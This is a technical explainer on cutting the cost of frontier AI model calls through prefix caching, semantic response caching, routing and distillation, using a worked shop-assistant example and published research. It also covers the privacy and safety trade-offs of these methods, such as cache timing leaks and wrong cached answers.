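# Reducing the cost of calls to frontier AI models by caching, routing and distillation

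## What a model call costs and how a call can be avoided

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. An application that uses one usually sends text over the internet to the company that runs the model, gets text back, and pays for both. Each exchange is a call. A short call costs a few cents or less, so the price matters mainly at high volume. A million calls a month at four cents each cost $40,000.

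Three kinds of methods lower the cost of model calls. Caching reuses earlier work, routing sends requests to cheaper models, and distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Some of these methods also change which model answers a user, whether any model does, and who can notice misuse, so a decision made to save money can affect how safely an application behaves.

### From prompt to price

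Suppose a customer asks a shop's online assistant about returning a pair of shoes. The application puts the question at the end of a longer text, the prompt, which also contains standing instructions, the shop's policies and any earlier messages in the conversation. It sends the prompt to the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The provider's software splits the prompt into tokens, called input tokens. The model processes these and then writes its answer one token at a time. The answer's tokens are called output tokens.

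Providers measure and price text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a long word may be split into several tokens. Kimi's *Model Pricing*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a rule of thumb of three to four English characters per token. Anthropic's *Pricing*, which covers the Claude models, gives estimates of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and about 125,000 for the PDF of a research paper.

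Input and output each have their own price, so the cost of a call is a sum of two products:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, charges in the same way but has a third category for cached input, billed at a lower rate.

An output token costs five times as much as an input token at Anthropic and OpenAI and for Google's Gemini 4 models, and three times as much for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The difference has a technical basis, since a model can process the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel but has to finish each output token before it can begin the next. Output also includes more than the user sees. Many models write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text in which they work towards the final answer. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single output price for "response and reasoning",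 so a two-sentence reply can cost as much as several pages of text.

The table gives list prices from late 2026 for a frontier model, a small model and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The first two are Claude models, with prices from Anthropic's list, and the third price comes from Kimi's price page. The last column applies the formula to a request with 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens.

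| Model | Kind | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | frontier | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.064 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | small | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0008 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.024 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, the same as Anthropic's frontier price. Haiku's price is five times as high for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens. Prices for open-weight models vary widely. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, and Yotta Labs (2026) report $0.30 and $1.20 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at peak hours and half that at other times. These prices are for calling the developer's own service. A deployer who downloads the model pays for hardware instead, and Yotta Labs report that in practice V4.1 Flash needs at least a server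 with eight graphics processors.

A model's list price is only a starting point for estimating cost, partly because it changes. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 and cut the price with the next version, while Google Cloud doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon to $4 and $20 when it ended a promotion on December 1, 2026. The price per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs. If one model uses 3,000 tokens to reason through a question that another answers in 500, the second can cost several times as much per output token and still be cheaper. Solvimon makes the same point about Kimi, saying that token efficiency per task determines the real bill. Comparing two models' costs therefore requires running the same tasks through both and comparing the bills.

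### Why agents multiply the bill

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser. Each step is a separate call. The model carries nothing over between calls, so the application sends the whole history each time: the instructions, the task, every page the agent has read and everything it has written so far. Google Cloud processes and bills the tokens of past turns again in every new turn of its Live API, a service for spoken conversation. Anthropic likewise counts web search results as input in later turns.

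Some arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. Let an agent start with a prompt of P tokens, and let each step add a tokens to the history. Step 1 then reads P tokens, step 2 reads P + a, and so on, so that over n steps the agent reads

n × P + a × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total. Take a starting prompt of 6,000 tokens, and let every step add 3,000: one average web page, plus about 500 tokens that the agent writes itself. By the tenth step the prompt has grown to 33,000 tokens, but the deployer has paid for 195,000 input tokens, because the early material went through the model again and again. At the full price of Claude Fable 5.2 the ten steps cost $1.76. Twenty steps cost $5.92, more than three times as much for twice the work.

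Oz writes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, a guide from the software company Upstash, that the bill grows with the square of the session's length. This holds for long sessions, where the second term of the sum dominates. In short sessions the fixed opening matters more, and it can be large. For example, giving a Claude model Anthropic's set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to the opening, and these are sent again at every step.

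The dollar figures above assume that every input token is billed at full price. Providers discount repeated text, such as a resent history, so a well-built agent costs a good deal less to run. Even so, DeepSeek said when it announced V4.1-Flash that charges for cached input often make up a large share of what agents cost.

### What still runs

Under the formula, a deployer can spend less in a few ways. The obvious ones are shortening prompts and answers, which requires no special infrastructure. The methods that do require it differ in what still runs when a request arrives.

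With prefix caching, which providers sell as prompt caching, the same model still runs. The provider stores the model's internal processing of the start of a prompt and charges a lower rate for that part when another prompt begins with the same text. For Fable 5.2, the rate is $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. The model then writes a new answer at the usual output price. Providers also discount work that can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that need no immediate reply, and OpenAI takes 30 or 40 percent off background requests to several of its models, depending on how long the buyer will wait. A customer at a virtual counter will not wait, so prefix caching is the discount that matters for a live assistant.

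A response cache goes further and runs no model. It stores earlier answers and returns one when a new request matches a request that the application has already answered. The simplest kind requires an identical request. A semantic cache also accepts requests that it classifies as similar in meaning, so it finds matches more often but can return a wrong answer. For example, a customer who asks about returning shoes bought in a sale may receive the stored answer about shoes bought at full price. A stored answer that does not correctly answer the request is called a false hit.

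Routing still runs a model, but uses a cheaper one when that seems good enough. A router picks the model before any answer exists. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the application then passes some requests on to the more expensive model, which is called escalation. An escalated request costs more than it would have without the cascade, because the deployer pays for both answers. Anthropic advises customers to use Haiku, its small model, for simple tasks and its larger models for harder work.

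In distillation, the deployer collects answers from a large model, the teacher, trains a smaller model, the student, to produce similar ones, and then runs the student. Much of the spending comes up front, on gathering the answers and training the student, so distillation saves money only if enough requests follow. The deployer usually has to be able to train the student, which favours open-weight models, especially since OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service (further training of an existing GPT model) to new users. The teacher's provider may also forbid distillation.

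An application can combine these methods. It might check a response cache, then use a router to choose a model, and still get the prefix discount on that model.

### The example application

We can compare the methods by calculating what one application, the shop's assistant, would cost under each. The assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a month, each with 6,000 input tokens. The instructions and the shop's policies take up 5,000 of these tokens and are identical in every request. The other 1,000 contain the customer's question and any information specific to that customer. Each answer is 400 tokens long. The assistant can use a large model or a small one, and the prices for both are round, illustrative figures that don't come from any particular provider.

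| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Output, per million tokens | $25.00 | $2.50 |
| Input cost of one request | $0.03 | $0.003 |
| Output cost of one request | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| Cost of one request | $0.04 | $0.004 |
| Cost of a month | $40,000 | $4,000 |

Input tokens account for three quarters of this bill, even though an output token costs five times as much as an input token. This is common for applications that send long instructions and receive short replies. An application that writes reports would spend a larger share on output.

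The large model's price falls between those of two real models, Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 and $20) and Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40). The tenfold price gap between the large and small models is harder to defend as typical, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, while Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much as Haiku 5.5. The example therefore understates the savings from routing if a model like Haiku can do the job, and overstates them if the job needs a model nearer the top of the range. It also ignores variation in the length of requests.

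### The parties, and two questions about safety

Up to four parties take part in a call. The user asks the question. The deployer, here the shop, is the organisation whose application sends the request to a model on the user's behalf. The provider runs the model. A fourth party may run a gateway between the deployer and the provider, as Yotta Labs does. A gateway is a service that forwards requests to several providers and may choose the model. One organisation can fill more than one role, and a deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside provider.

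When every request went to one model, it was easy to tell who determined the answer, because the provider had trained the model and the deployer had picked it. With caches and routers, the text on the user's screen may come from a model that someone else picked a moment ago, or from an answer that a model wrote last month for another customer. Providers also switch models. After DeepSeek retired V4-Flash in September 2026, requests that still named it went to V4.1-Flash for the time being. Some switches are made for safety. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in most Claude applications, queries that trigger the model's cybersecurity or biology safeguards go to an older, less capable Claude model. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account checks that a provider uses to try to prevent harmful use. They differ between models, so a router that selects models only by price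 and quality may choose one with weaker safeguards without anyone having decided to.

How a request is handled also affects who can see the exchange. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, but it can monitor only the calls that reach it. If the shop answers from its response cache or from a student model on its own server, the provider receives nothing, and the shop has to detect misuse itself. A gateway, by contrast, adds another company that can read what the customer wrote.

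## Prefix caching for repeated prompts

The shop's assistant is well suited to prefix caching because it sends the same 5,000 tokens of instructions and policies a million times a month. The provider still receives every request, and the only change customers might notice is a faster reply.

### Why repeated text can cost less

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. In each of its many layers, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To process a token, the model compares it with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes in their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. In "The shoes arrived on Monday but they don't fit", the result for "they" might draw mainly on the value of "shoes".

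In nearly all chat models, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that open with the same 5,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. The provider can store them after the first request and load them for the second, so the model only has to process the new tokens. A different model can't use them because it computes different keys and values for the same tokens.

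For the same reason, a small change near the start of a prompt makes most of the cache unusable. Suppose the shop's instructions open with the date. When the date changes, so do its key and value. The keys and values of every later token depend partly on the date, so the stored numbers for all of them are now wrong, even where the text is identical. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running models, detects such changes. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a code computed from its own tokens and the previous block's label. One changed token alters the label of its block and of every block after it, so the program can reuse only the blocks before the change.

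Output gets no discount because the model has to compute each new token from everything before it, including the customer's question. Even when a request is repeated exactly, the model generates the output again, and OpenAI warns that the answer may be different. A response cache would instead return the old answer.

### What the providers charge

Storing a prefix is called a write, and reusing it is called a read. A breakpoint marks where the stored prefix ends. The table compares current terms from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's guide, and Google's documentation for Google Cloud and for its developer service. It lists write and read prices as multiples of the normal input price.

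| | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Google, implicit caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on by | developer | default | default |
| Breakpoints | automatic, or up to four set by the developer | automatic, set by the developer, or both | automatic |
| Minimum length | 512 tokens on most recent models, up to 4,096 on older ones | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens on recent Gemini 3 models |
| Lifetime | 5 minutes or 1 hour | at least 30 minutes or 12 hours | 24 hours at most, usually less |
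| Write price | 1.25 or 2 | 1.25 or 2.5 | 1 |
| Read price | 0.1, but 0.05 or 0.025 on some models | 0.1, but 0.05 on two models | 0.1, but 0.05 on Gemini 4 |

The higher write prices are for longer cache lifetimes. Each read restarts Anthropic's five-minute lifetime at no extra charge, so an application that reuses a prefix at least every five minutes can keep it cached all day at the lower write price. Google is moving towards the other two providers' write pricing. Google Cloud will charge 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on some Gemini 4 models from January 12, 2027.

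Google's implicit caching does not guarantee savings, according to the company's *Context caching*. A developer who wants a guaranteed discount can create an explicit cache, which lasts 60 minutes by default, and pay for storage. Google lists storage at $1.00 to $4.50 per million tokens per hour. At the higher rate, storing the shop's 5,000 tokens costs about $16 a month.

OpenAI launched prompt caching in 2024 with a 50 percent discount on cached input (*Prompt Caching in the API*). Discounts now reach 95 percent.

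### When caching pays

Let one unit be the normal price of processing the prefix once, w the price of a write and r the price of a read. Using the prefix n times within its lifetime costs

w + (n − 1) × r

units with caching and n units without. At w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, two uses cost 1.35 units instead of 2, and ten cost 2.15 instead of 10. A single reuse therefore more than repays the surcharge. The longer lifetimes need a third use: two uses cost 2.1 units at Anthropic's one-hour rate and 2.6 at OpenAI's twelve-hour rate.

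For steady traffic, caching saves money once the share of requests that find the prefix in the cache exceeds (w − 1)/(w − r), assuming all other requests write it again. Here w and r are the prices of writing to and reading from the cache, as multiples of the normal input price. With a read price of 0.1, the threshold is 22 percent for a write price of 1.25 and 53 percent for a write price of 2.

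Applied to the shop's assistant, with reads at a tenth of the large model's input price, the cost of a request looks like this:

| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and policies, read from the cache | 5,000 | $0.50 | $0.0025 |
| Question and customer's details | 1,000 | $5.00 | $0.0050 |
| Answer | 400 | $25.00 | $0.0100 |
| Total | | | $0.0175 |

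The request cost $0.04 before caching, so the monthly bill falls from $40,000 to $17,500. This excludes cache writes, but even if the prefix expired every five minutes, rewriting it around the clock would add only about $250 a month. If cache reads were free, the bill would still be $15,000. The answer now accounts for more than half of the cost, and caching can't reduce that part.

### Keeping the start of the prompt identical

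The work for the deployer is mostly a matter of ordering the prompt and then leaving it alone.

1. Put stable text first: tool definitions, standing instructions, reference material.
2. Put whatever varies last, including the date, the customer's name and the question.
3. Where the provider allows it, set a breakpoint at the end of the stable text.
4. Keep tools and settings the same between requests. To disable a tool for one request, use the setting that blocks it and leave its definition in place. At Anthropic, a changed tool definition invalidates the entire cache, because tool definitions come first in the prompt.
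5. In a conversation, add new messages at the end and don't rewrite old ones. Summarising the history shortens the prompt but changes the prefix, so compare the total cost before and after.
6. Log how many tokens each request wrote to the cache and read from it.

The last step is important because a caching failure raises the bill without affecting the quality of the answers. For example, Anthropic's API returns no error when a prompt is too short to cache. The request runs at full price, and both counters stay at zero.

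Another mistake causes a cache write on every request and no reads. In Anthropic's example, a developer sets the breakpoint after a block that contains a timestamp, so the provider stores a new prefix each time and never finds a match. If the shop did this, it would pay the write surcharge on all 6,000 input tokens of every request. Its monthly bill would be $47,500, which is $7,500 more than without caching.

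Some causes of cache misses are hard to spot in the text of a prompt. Some programming languages, such as Swift and Go, may shuffle the fields of a tool call when they convert it to text, which prevents a match. Anthropic makes a stored prefix available only once the first response has begun, so simultaneous requests can miss it. OpenAI keeps each prefix on individual machines, and during heavy traffic some requests can go to a machine that doesn't have it.

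OpenAI recommends tracking the hit rate, the share of input tokens that came from the cache. The shop's rate can't exceed 83 percent, since 1,000 of its 6,000 tokens are always new. OpenAI describes a deployment for grading finished conversations that reached about 70 percent, and an agent with long conversations that passed 90 percent.

Adding text to a prompt just below the minimum length for caching can save money. OpenAI calculates that if ten requests share a prefix of at least 221 tokens, it is worth expanding the prefix to 1,024 tokens. The added text should be useful, such as more examples, and the deployer should check that it doesn't make the answers worse.

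### What caching saves in long agent tasks

Agents resend their whole history at every step, so their prompts repeat the most text. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of caching in over 500 sessions in which agents searched the web to answer difficult research questions. Each session began with a 10,000-token prompt of instructions. The researchers controlled what the providers could cache by inserting a unique identifier, since no text after it could match an earlier request. Placing it at the start gave them a baseline without caching. In other sessions they placed one after the instructions, placed one after the instructions and another after every tool result, or used none.

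The table shows the range of cost savings across these three caching strategies. The last two columns give the change in time to the first output token when caching only the instructions and when caching everything.

| Model | Discount on cached input | Saving in total cost | Wait, instructions only | Wait, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 79–81% | −10.5% | −9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 78–79% | −22.9% | −21.8% |
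| GPT-4o | 50% | 46–48% | −30.9% | +8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 28–41% | −6.1% | −6.0% |

Every strategy produced large savings. The savings grew with the length of the instructions, reaching 89 percent for GPT-5.2 at 50,000 tokens, but hardly changed between 3 and 50 tool calls. Caching everything made GPT-4o slower, probably because it took time to store tool results that no later session would use.

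The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Lumer and colleagues filled the caches with warm-up calls and counted those writes separately, which slightly overstates the savings from caching. They also report a 54 percent saving for GPT-4o with the longest instructions, but a half-price discount can't save more than 50 percent, so some of the saving must come from sessions that happened to use fewer tokens.

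Lumer and colleagues found little extra saving from caching the conversation as well as the instructions, but in their sessions the instructions were the larger part. In the agent described earlier, which starts with 6,000 tokens and adds 3,000 at each step, the conversation becomes the larger part. Its ten steps cost $1.76 on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching. Caching only the first 6,000 tokens lowers this to $1.35. Caching the whole growing history lowers it to $0.56, because the deployer pays the full price plus the surcharge once for each token and a fortieth of the price each later time. Twenty steps then cost $1.16 instead of $5.92, so doubling the number of steps only about doubles the cost, provided that each step starts before the cache expires.

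### What a fast answer can reveal

A request whose opening is already in the cache gets its first token sooner. If a provider's customers all share one cache, a fast response to a text that a customer has never sent before suggests that somebody else sent it recently. Someone who can guess the wording of a confidential document could in principle check whether another customer had submitted it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether real services had this problem. They compared two sets of 250 response times. For one set, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then timed the response to another prompt whose first 95 percent was identical. For the other, they timed the response to an entirely new prompt. Without caching, the two sets should look alike. The researchers counted a difference only if chance would produce it less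 than once in a hundred million tests. They ran the comparison within one account, then between two users in one organisation, then between unrelated customers, to find out how widely each provider shared its cache.

An audit of 17 providers in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but it shared a cache this widely only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation, as its documentation said. Eight is a minimum, because the audit found no difference in timing at DeepSeek even though DeepSeek's responses reported cached tokens.

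The practical danger was limited because Gu and colleagues could detect that someone had sent a text they already had, but failed to reconstruct an unknown prompt piece by piece. One wrong guess prevents a match, and each guess enters the cache, which makes a second measurement unreliable. They thought prompts built on a known template, with a few blanks for personal details, might be easier to recover. After they informed the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

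The large providers now separate customers' caches as standard. OpenAI doesn't share caches across organisations, and Google Cloud separates them by project. Anthropic separates them by organisation and, on its own service, also by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation.

This protects the shop from other companies, but it doesn't protect the shop's customers from each other, because all their requests arrive under the shop's account. Sun and Xiao point out that resellers and applications often serve many people this way. They recommend a separate cache for each group that shouldn't learn about the others. This only works if the application tells the provider which group each request belongs to. OpenAI lets a deployer do this by attaching a different key to each customer's requests, and Google Cloud advises limiting cached data to a single user's session.

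*Mirage* (2026), a paper on defences against such timing leaks, notes that splitting the cache by user also ends reuse between users. If the shop gave every customer a separate cache and each asked one question, every request would write the 5,000 shared tokens again, and the month would cost $46,250. The shop can avoid this by setting the breakpoint right after its instructions and policies, so that the shared cache holds only its own text and nothing about any customer. An assistant that also caches its conversations needs a separate cache for each customer, and the shop can recover the cost of writing it only if that customer asks more than one question.

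## Reusing stored answers

With prefix caching in place, more than half of the shop's bill is for writing answers, often to questions that other customers have already asked. Reusing an answer from a response cache saves the shop the full $0.0175, but no model processes the new question, so the customer gets the stored answer even if it doesn't fit.

### From identical requests to similar ones

A cache that accepts only identical requests is a lookup table. The application computes a short code from the request's text and checks whether an answer is stored under that code. The shop would have to match on the question alone, since the customer's details make nearly every full prompt unique. Such a cache can't mix up two differently worded questions, but it misses most repeated questions because customers rarely use exactly the same words.

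A semantic cache also finds questions that are worded differently:

1. An embedding model, a small model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, turns the question into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more.
2. A search finds the stored question with the nearest vector.
3. The application computes how similar the two vectors are, usually as the cosine of the angle between them. Vectors that point the same way score 1.
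4. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the application returns the stored answer. If not, it calls the model and stores the new question and answer.

*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", which a semantic cache can match but a lookup table can't. The semantic cache has the extra step of computing a vector, which took 0.018 seconds in one of the paper's tests, compared with 0.32 seconds for a model call.

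### Why similar questions can need different answers

A semantic cache may return the wrong answer when two questions have similar wording but different answers. For example, a shop might answer no to "Can I return shoes that I have worn outside?" and yes to "Can I return shoes that I haven't worn outside?" The questions share their topic and nearly all their words, so their vectors are likely to be close, and the cache may answer the second question with the "no" stored for the first. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) uses the example of pausing and cancelling a subscription.

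The score measures how similar two questions are, but a stored answer should be reused only if it fits the new question. If the questions about worn and unworn shoes score higher than two harmless rewordings of another question, any threshold that accepts the rewordings will also let through the wrong answer about the shoes. A better formula for comparing vectors may not help either. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that an embedding compresses the text, and that no comparison of vectors can recover a detail lost in the compression.

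Xin and Abouelseoud tested fixed thresholds on 60,000 chat prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and on 150,000 web searches. The percentages below are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat prompts: hits | Chat prompts: wrong answers | Web searches: hits | Web searches: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
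| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

The true error rates could be lower, because a hit counts as wrong whenever the test data place the two questions in different groups, even if they differ only in word order. After checking a sample by hand, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that over 80 percent of the "wrong" hits at a similarity of 0.97 or more were usable. The true rates could also be higher, because they stored every request, including those that already had a match, which gave later questions more entries to match. Zhang and colleagues replayed the LMArena prompts at a threshold of 0.90 and found that only 15.8 percent of hits were valid. Their cache stores a question only when it finds no match, as a working cache normally does, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

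### A separate decision for each stored answer

vCache, the system that Schroeder and colleagues built, has no global threshold. The deployer sets an error limit δ, the largest acceptable share of requests that receive a wrong answer. vCache then learns how far it can trust each stored answer. It sometimes calls the model despite a match, checks whether the new answer agrees with the stored one, and records the result along with the similarity score. For answers longer than a few words, another model call makes this comparison.

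From these records, vCache fits an S-shaped curve for each entry, which gives the probability p that the stored answer is right at a given similarity. It then calls the model with probability

1 − δ/(1 − p)

and otherwise returns the stored answer. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and p is 95 percent. vCache calls the model 80 percent of the time and reuses the answer 20 percent of the time. One in twenty of those reuses is wrong, which makes 1 percent overall. Once p reaches 99 percent, vCache always reuses the answer. It has few observations per entry, so it works with a cautiously low estimate of p. The guarantee assumes that the mix of requests doesn't change over time and that the S-shaped curve fits.

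Schroeder and colleagues compared vCache with fixed thresholds on the LMArena prompts. The last column divides the wrong answers by the hits.

| Method | Setting | Hits | Wrong answers | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Fixed threshold | 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Fixed threshold | 0.97 | 67% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| vCache | 2% limit | 41% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
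| vCache | 3% limit | 46% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| vCache | 5% limit | 54% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

On 45,000 classification prompts with a 2 percent error limit, vCache reused stored answers for 35.5 percent of requests and got 1.2 percent of all requests wrong. It cut the running time from 240 to 170 minutes.

Other researchers have measured lower hit rates with vCache. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) reports 30.5 percent on LMArena prompts with a 2 percent error limit, and Xin and Abouelseoud got only 3.1 percent with a 3 percent limit. vCache needs about four observations of an entry before it reuses the answer. Because Xin and Abouelseoud stored every request, rewordings of the same question matched many different entries, and few entries collected enough observations. A deployer should therefore measure the hit rate on its own traffic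 before relying on the published one.

The limit also covers only reused answers that differ from what the model would say. If the model was wrong when it wrote the stored answer and would make the same mistake again, vCache counts the reuse as correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on reusing the work of AI agents, tested a version of vCache with models that answered 8 to 38 percent of questions correctly, and 62 to 92 percent of the cache's hits were wrong.

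### Spending the whole error budget

Cui and colleagues found that vCache makes only 12 to 55 percent of the errors that its limit allows, which means it sends the model many questions that the cache could have answered. In 33 to 64 percent of its decisions, the nearest entry had fewer than four observations, so vCache couldn't reuse the answer. It also applies the limit to each request separately, so a very safe match can't make up for a slightly riskier one.

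The Surplus cache applies the error limit to all traffic combined. With a 1 percent limit, 10,000 requests may produce up to 100 wrong answers. If 3,000 of those requests match stored answers with a 0.5 percent risk of error, reusing those answers would produce about 15 errors. The remaining 85 allowed errors would let Surplus reuse answers for another 1,700 matches with a 5 percent risk, which vCache would reuse only a fifth of the time.

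To estimate which matches are risky, Surplus groups rewordings of the same question and pools their observations, so a new entry can be useful before it has any observations of its own. It sorts requests into 48 risk levels and reuses answers starting with the safest, as long as the estimated total of wrong answers stays within the error budget. As an audit, it also sends the model a random sample of the requests it would otherwise answer from the cache. If the estimated errors exceed the budget, Surplus stops reusing answers at the riskiest levels.

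The table compares hit rates on three sets of requests in random order.

| Requests | vCache, 1% limit | Surplus, 1% limit | vCache, 2% limit | Surplus, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,037 chat prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| 36,000 classification prompts | 17.4% | 25.5% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| 120,000 web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% | 6.6% | 11.9% |

When the average includes a 0.5 percent limit, Surplus had 40 percent more hits. Outside web search, nearly all of the gain came at the stricter limits. Cui and colleagues also tested two sets of requests whose mix changes over time. Across all five sets and three limits, Surplus's error rate never exceeded 84 percent of the limit. vCache exceeded its limit only when the classification prompts arrived sorted by type, by up to 43 percent. At a 1 percent limit, though, vCache stayed within the limit on those sorted prompts and had slightly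 more hits than Surplus.

These hit rates depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. When Cui and colleagues had a strict AI model judge the answers to the chat prompts, the hit rates at a 1 percent limit fell to 4.8 percent for Surplus and 3.0 percent for vCache.

*MVR-cache* (2026), another successor to vCache, keeps vCache's decision rule but splits each prompt into segments and compares several vectors. Its paper reports much higher hit rates than vCache's, but when Cui and colleagues tested it on web searches, the hit rate rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 percent. A successor by Xin and Abouelseoud has a small model check matches with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.97 before the cache returns them. Without extra training, the checker helped on chat prompts but did worse than a fixed threshold on web searches. After training on examples from the same traffic, it beat the fixed threshold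 in all 18 comparisons, by up to 6.9 percentage points in hit rate at the same error rate. The check adds roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds to the average request.

Köster, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBoost*, let a small language model decide whether to answer from stored material or call a larger model. The system matched the larger model's accuracy, but the researchers drew their 5,000 test requests from only 768 exam questions, which guaranteed a high rate of repeats.

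### How many hits can be right

A high hit rate can be a warning sign. Let r be the share of requests that a stored answer could correctly answer, and h the hit rate. The correct hits can't exceed r. If h is larger than r, at least h − r of all requests get a wrong answer, which is a share of

1 − r/h

of the hits. If 10 percent of requests are answerable from the store and the cache answers 20 percent, at least half of its hits are wrong, however well it chooses among them.

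Cui and colleagues found that 30 percent of the web searches in their test had no equivalent, so r was at most 70 percent. A threshold of 0.80 produced hits for 85.6 percent of searches, so at least 18 percent of those hits must have been wrong. By the benchmark's labels, 40 percent of the hits were wrong.

A deployer can estimate r before building anything by matching a few hundred past requests to the most similar earlier ones and asking a reviewer how many of the old answers would have been acceptable. For customer support, the result may be low. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this on Amazon's and Comcast's public Twitter exchanges with customers. Among questions with a near match, a stored reply was reusable about 1 percent of the time for Amazon and between 1 and 5 percent for Comcast, depending on the period. They counted a reply as reusable only if the company had sent almost the same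 one to both customers. This test is strict, since two different replies can both be right, but the low rates are a reason for a deployer to check its own traffic before assuming a 20 percent hit rate.

### When the cache loses money

If the shop does reach a 20 percent hit rate, the cache answers 200,000 requests a month without a model call and saves $3,500. Computing and searching vectors for all one million requests costs $100 in this example, which leaves $3,400. If 2 percent of the hits are false, 4,000 customers get a wrong answer. The cache then loses money if a wrong answer costs the shop more than $0.85 on average ($3,400 divided by 4,000).

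| False hits, as a share of hits | Wrong answers a month | Cost per wrong answer at which the cache breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | $3.40 |
| 2% | 4,000 | $0.85 |
| 10% | 20,000 | $0.17 |
| 50% | 100,000 | $0.034 |

A customer who returns worn shoes because the assistant wrongly said this was allowed could easily cost the shop more than 85 cents in postage and staff time. Questions about opening hours carry less risk, so the shop might cache only answers on topics where a mistake would cost little.

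vCache and Surplus limit errors as a share of all requests, while the 2 percent here is a share of hits. At a hit rate of 20 percent, a 2 percent limit would allow one hit in ten to be wrong. To keep false hits at 2 percent of hits, the shop would have to set the limit at 0.4 percent of requests.

Comparing answers also costs money if the cache learns from its misses. If the small model read 1,000 tokens after each of the 800,000 misses, the input would cost $400, and the break-even point would fall to $0.75. It would fall further if the shop also adopted routing, because each avoided call would then save less.

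### What a shared cache must not hold

Any answer in a shared cache may be sent to another customer, which discloses personal data if the answer contains a name, an address or an order number. Xin and Abouelseoud note that even standard support replies often include the customer's name or order number. The other customer receives the text itself, whereas with prefix caching they could learn at most that somebody had sent a certain text.

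The shop can reduce this risk by checking the cache before adding customer details to the prompt, and by storing only answers the model wrote without those details. It also has to filter the questions, since customers type in order numbers themselves.

The application should never reuse a stored answer for a question such as "When will my parcel arrive?", which has a different answer for each person, or for a follow-up such as "And in blue?", which makes sense only within its conversation. If the answer depends on the customer's country or type of membership, the application should return only answers stored for the same country or type.

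Even a stored answer that matches the question perfectly can be out of date. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, built a cache called FreshCache for assistants that search the web. They collected pages for about 8,000 questions and checked them again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and a week. From the changes they calculated half-lives, the time after which a page has a 50 percent chance of having changed. They assumed that answers go out of date somewhat faster than pages, and FreshCache reuses an answer only while the estimated risk that it is out of date is 10 percent or less. The last column shows how long an answer can be reused under this formula.

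| Type of question | Half-life | Reuse an answer for up to |
|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Company facts and policies | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| News and finance | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Traffic and weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | never |

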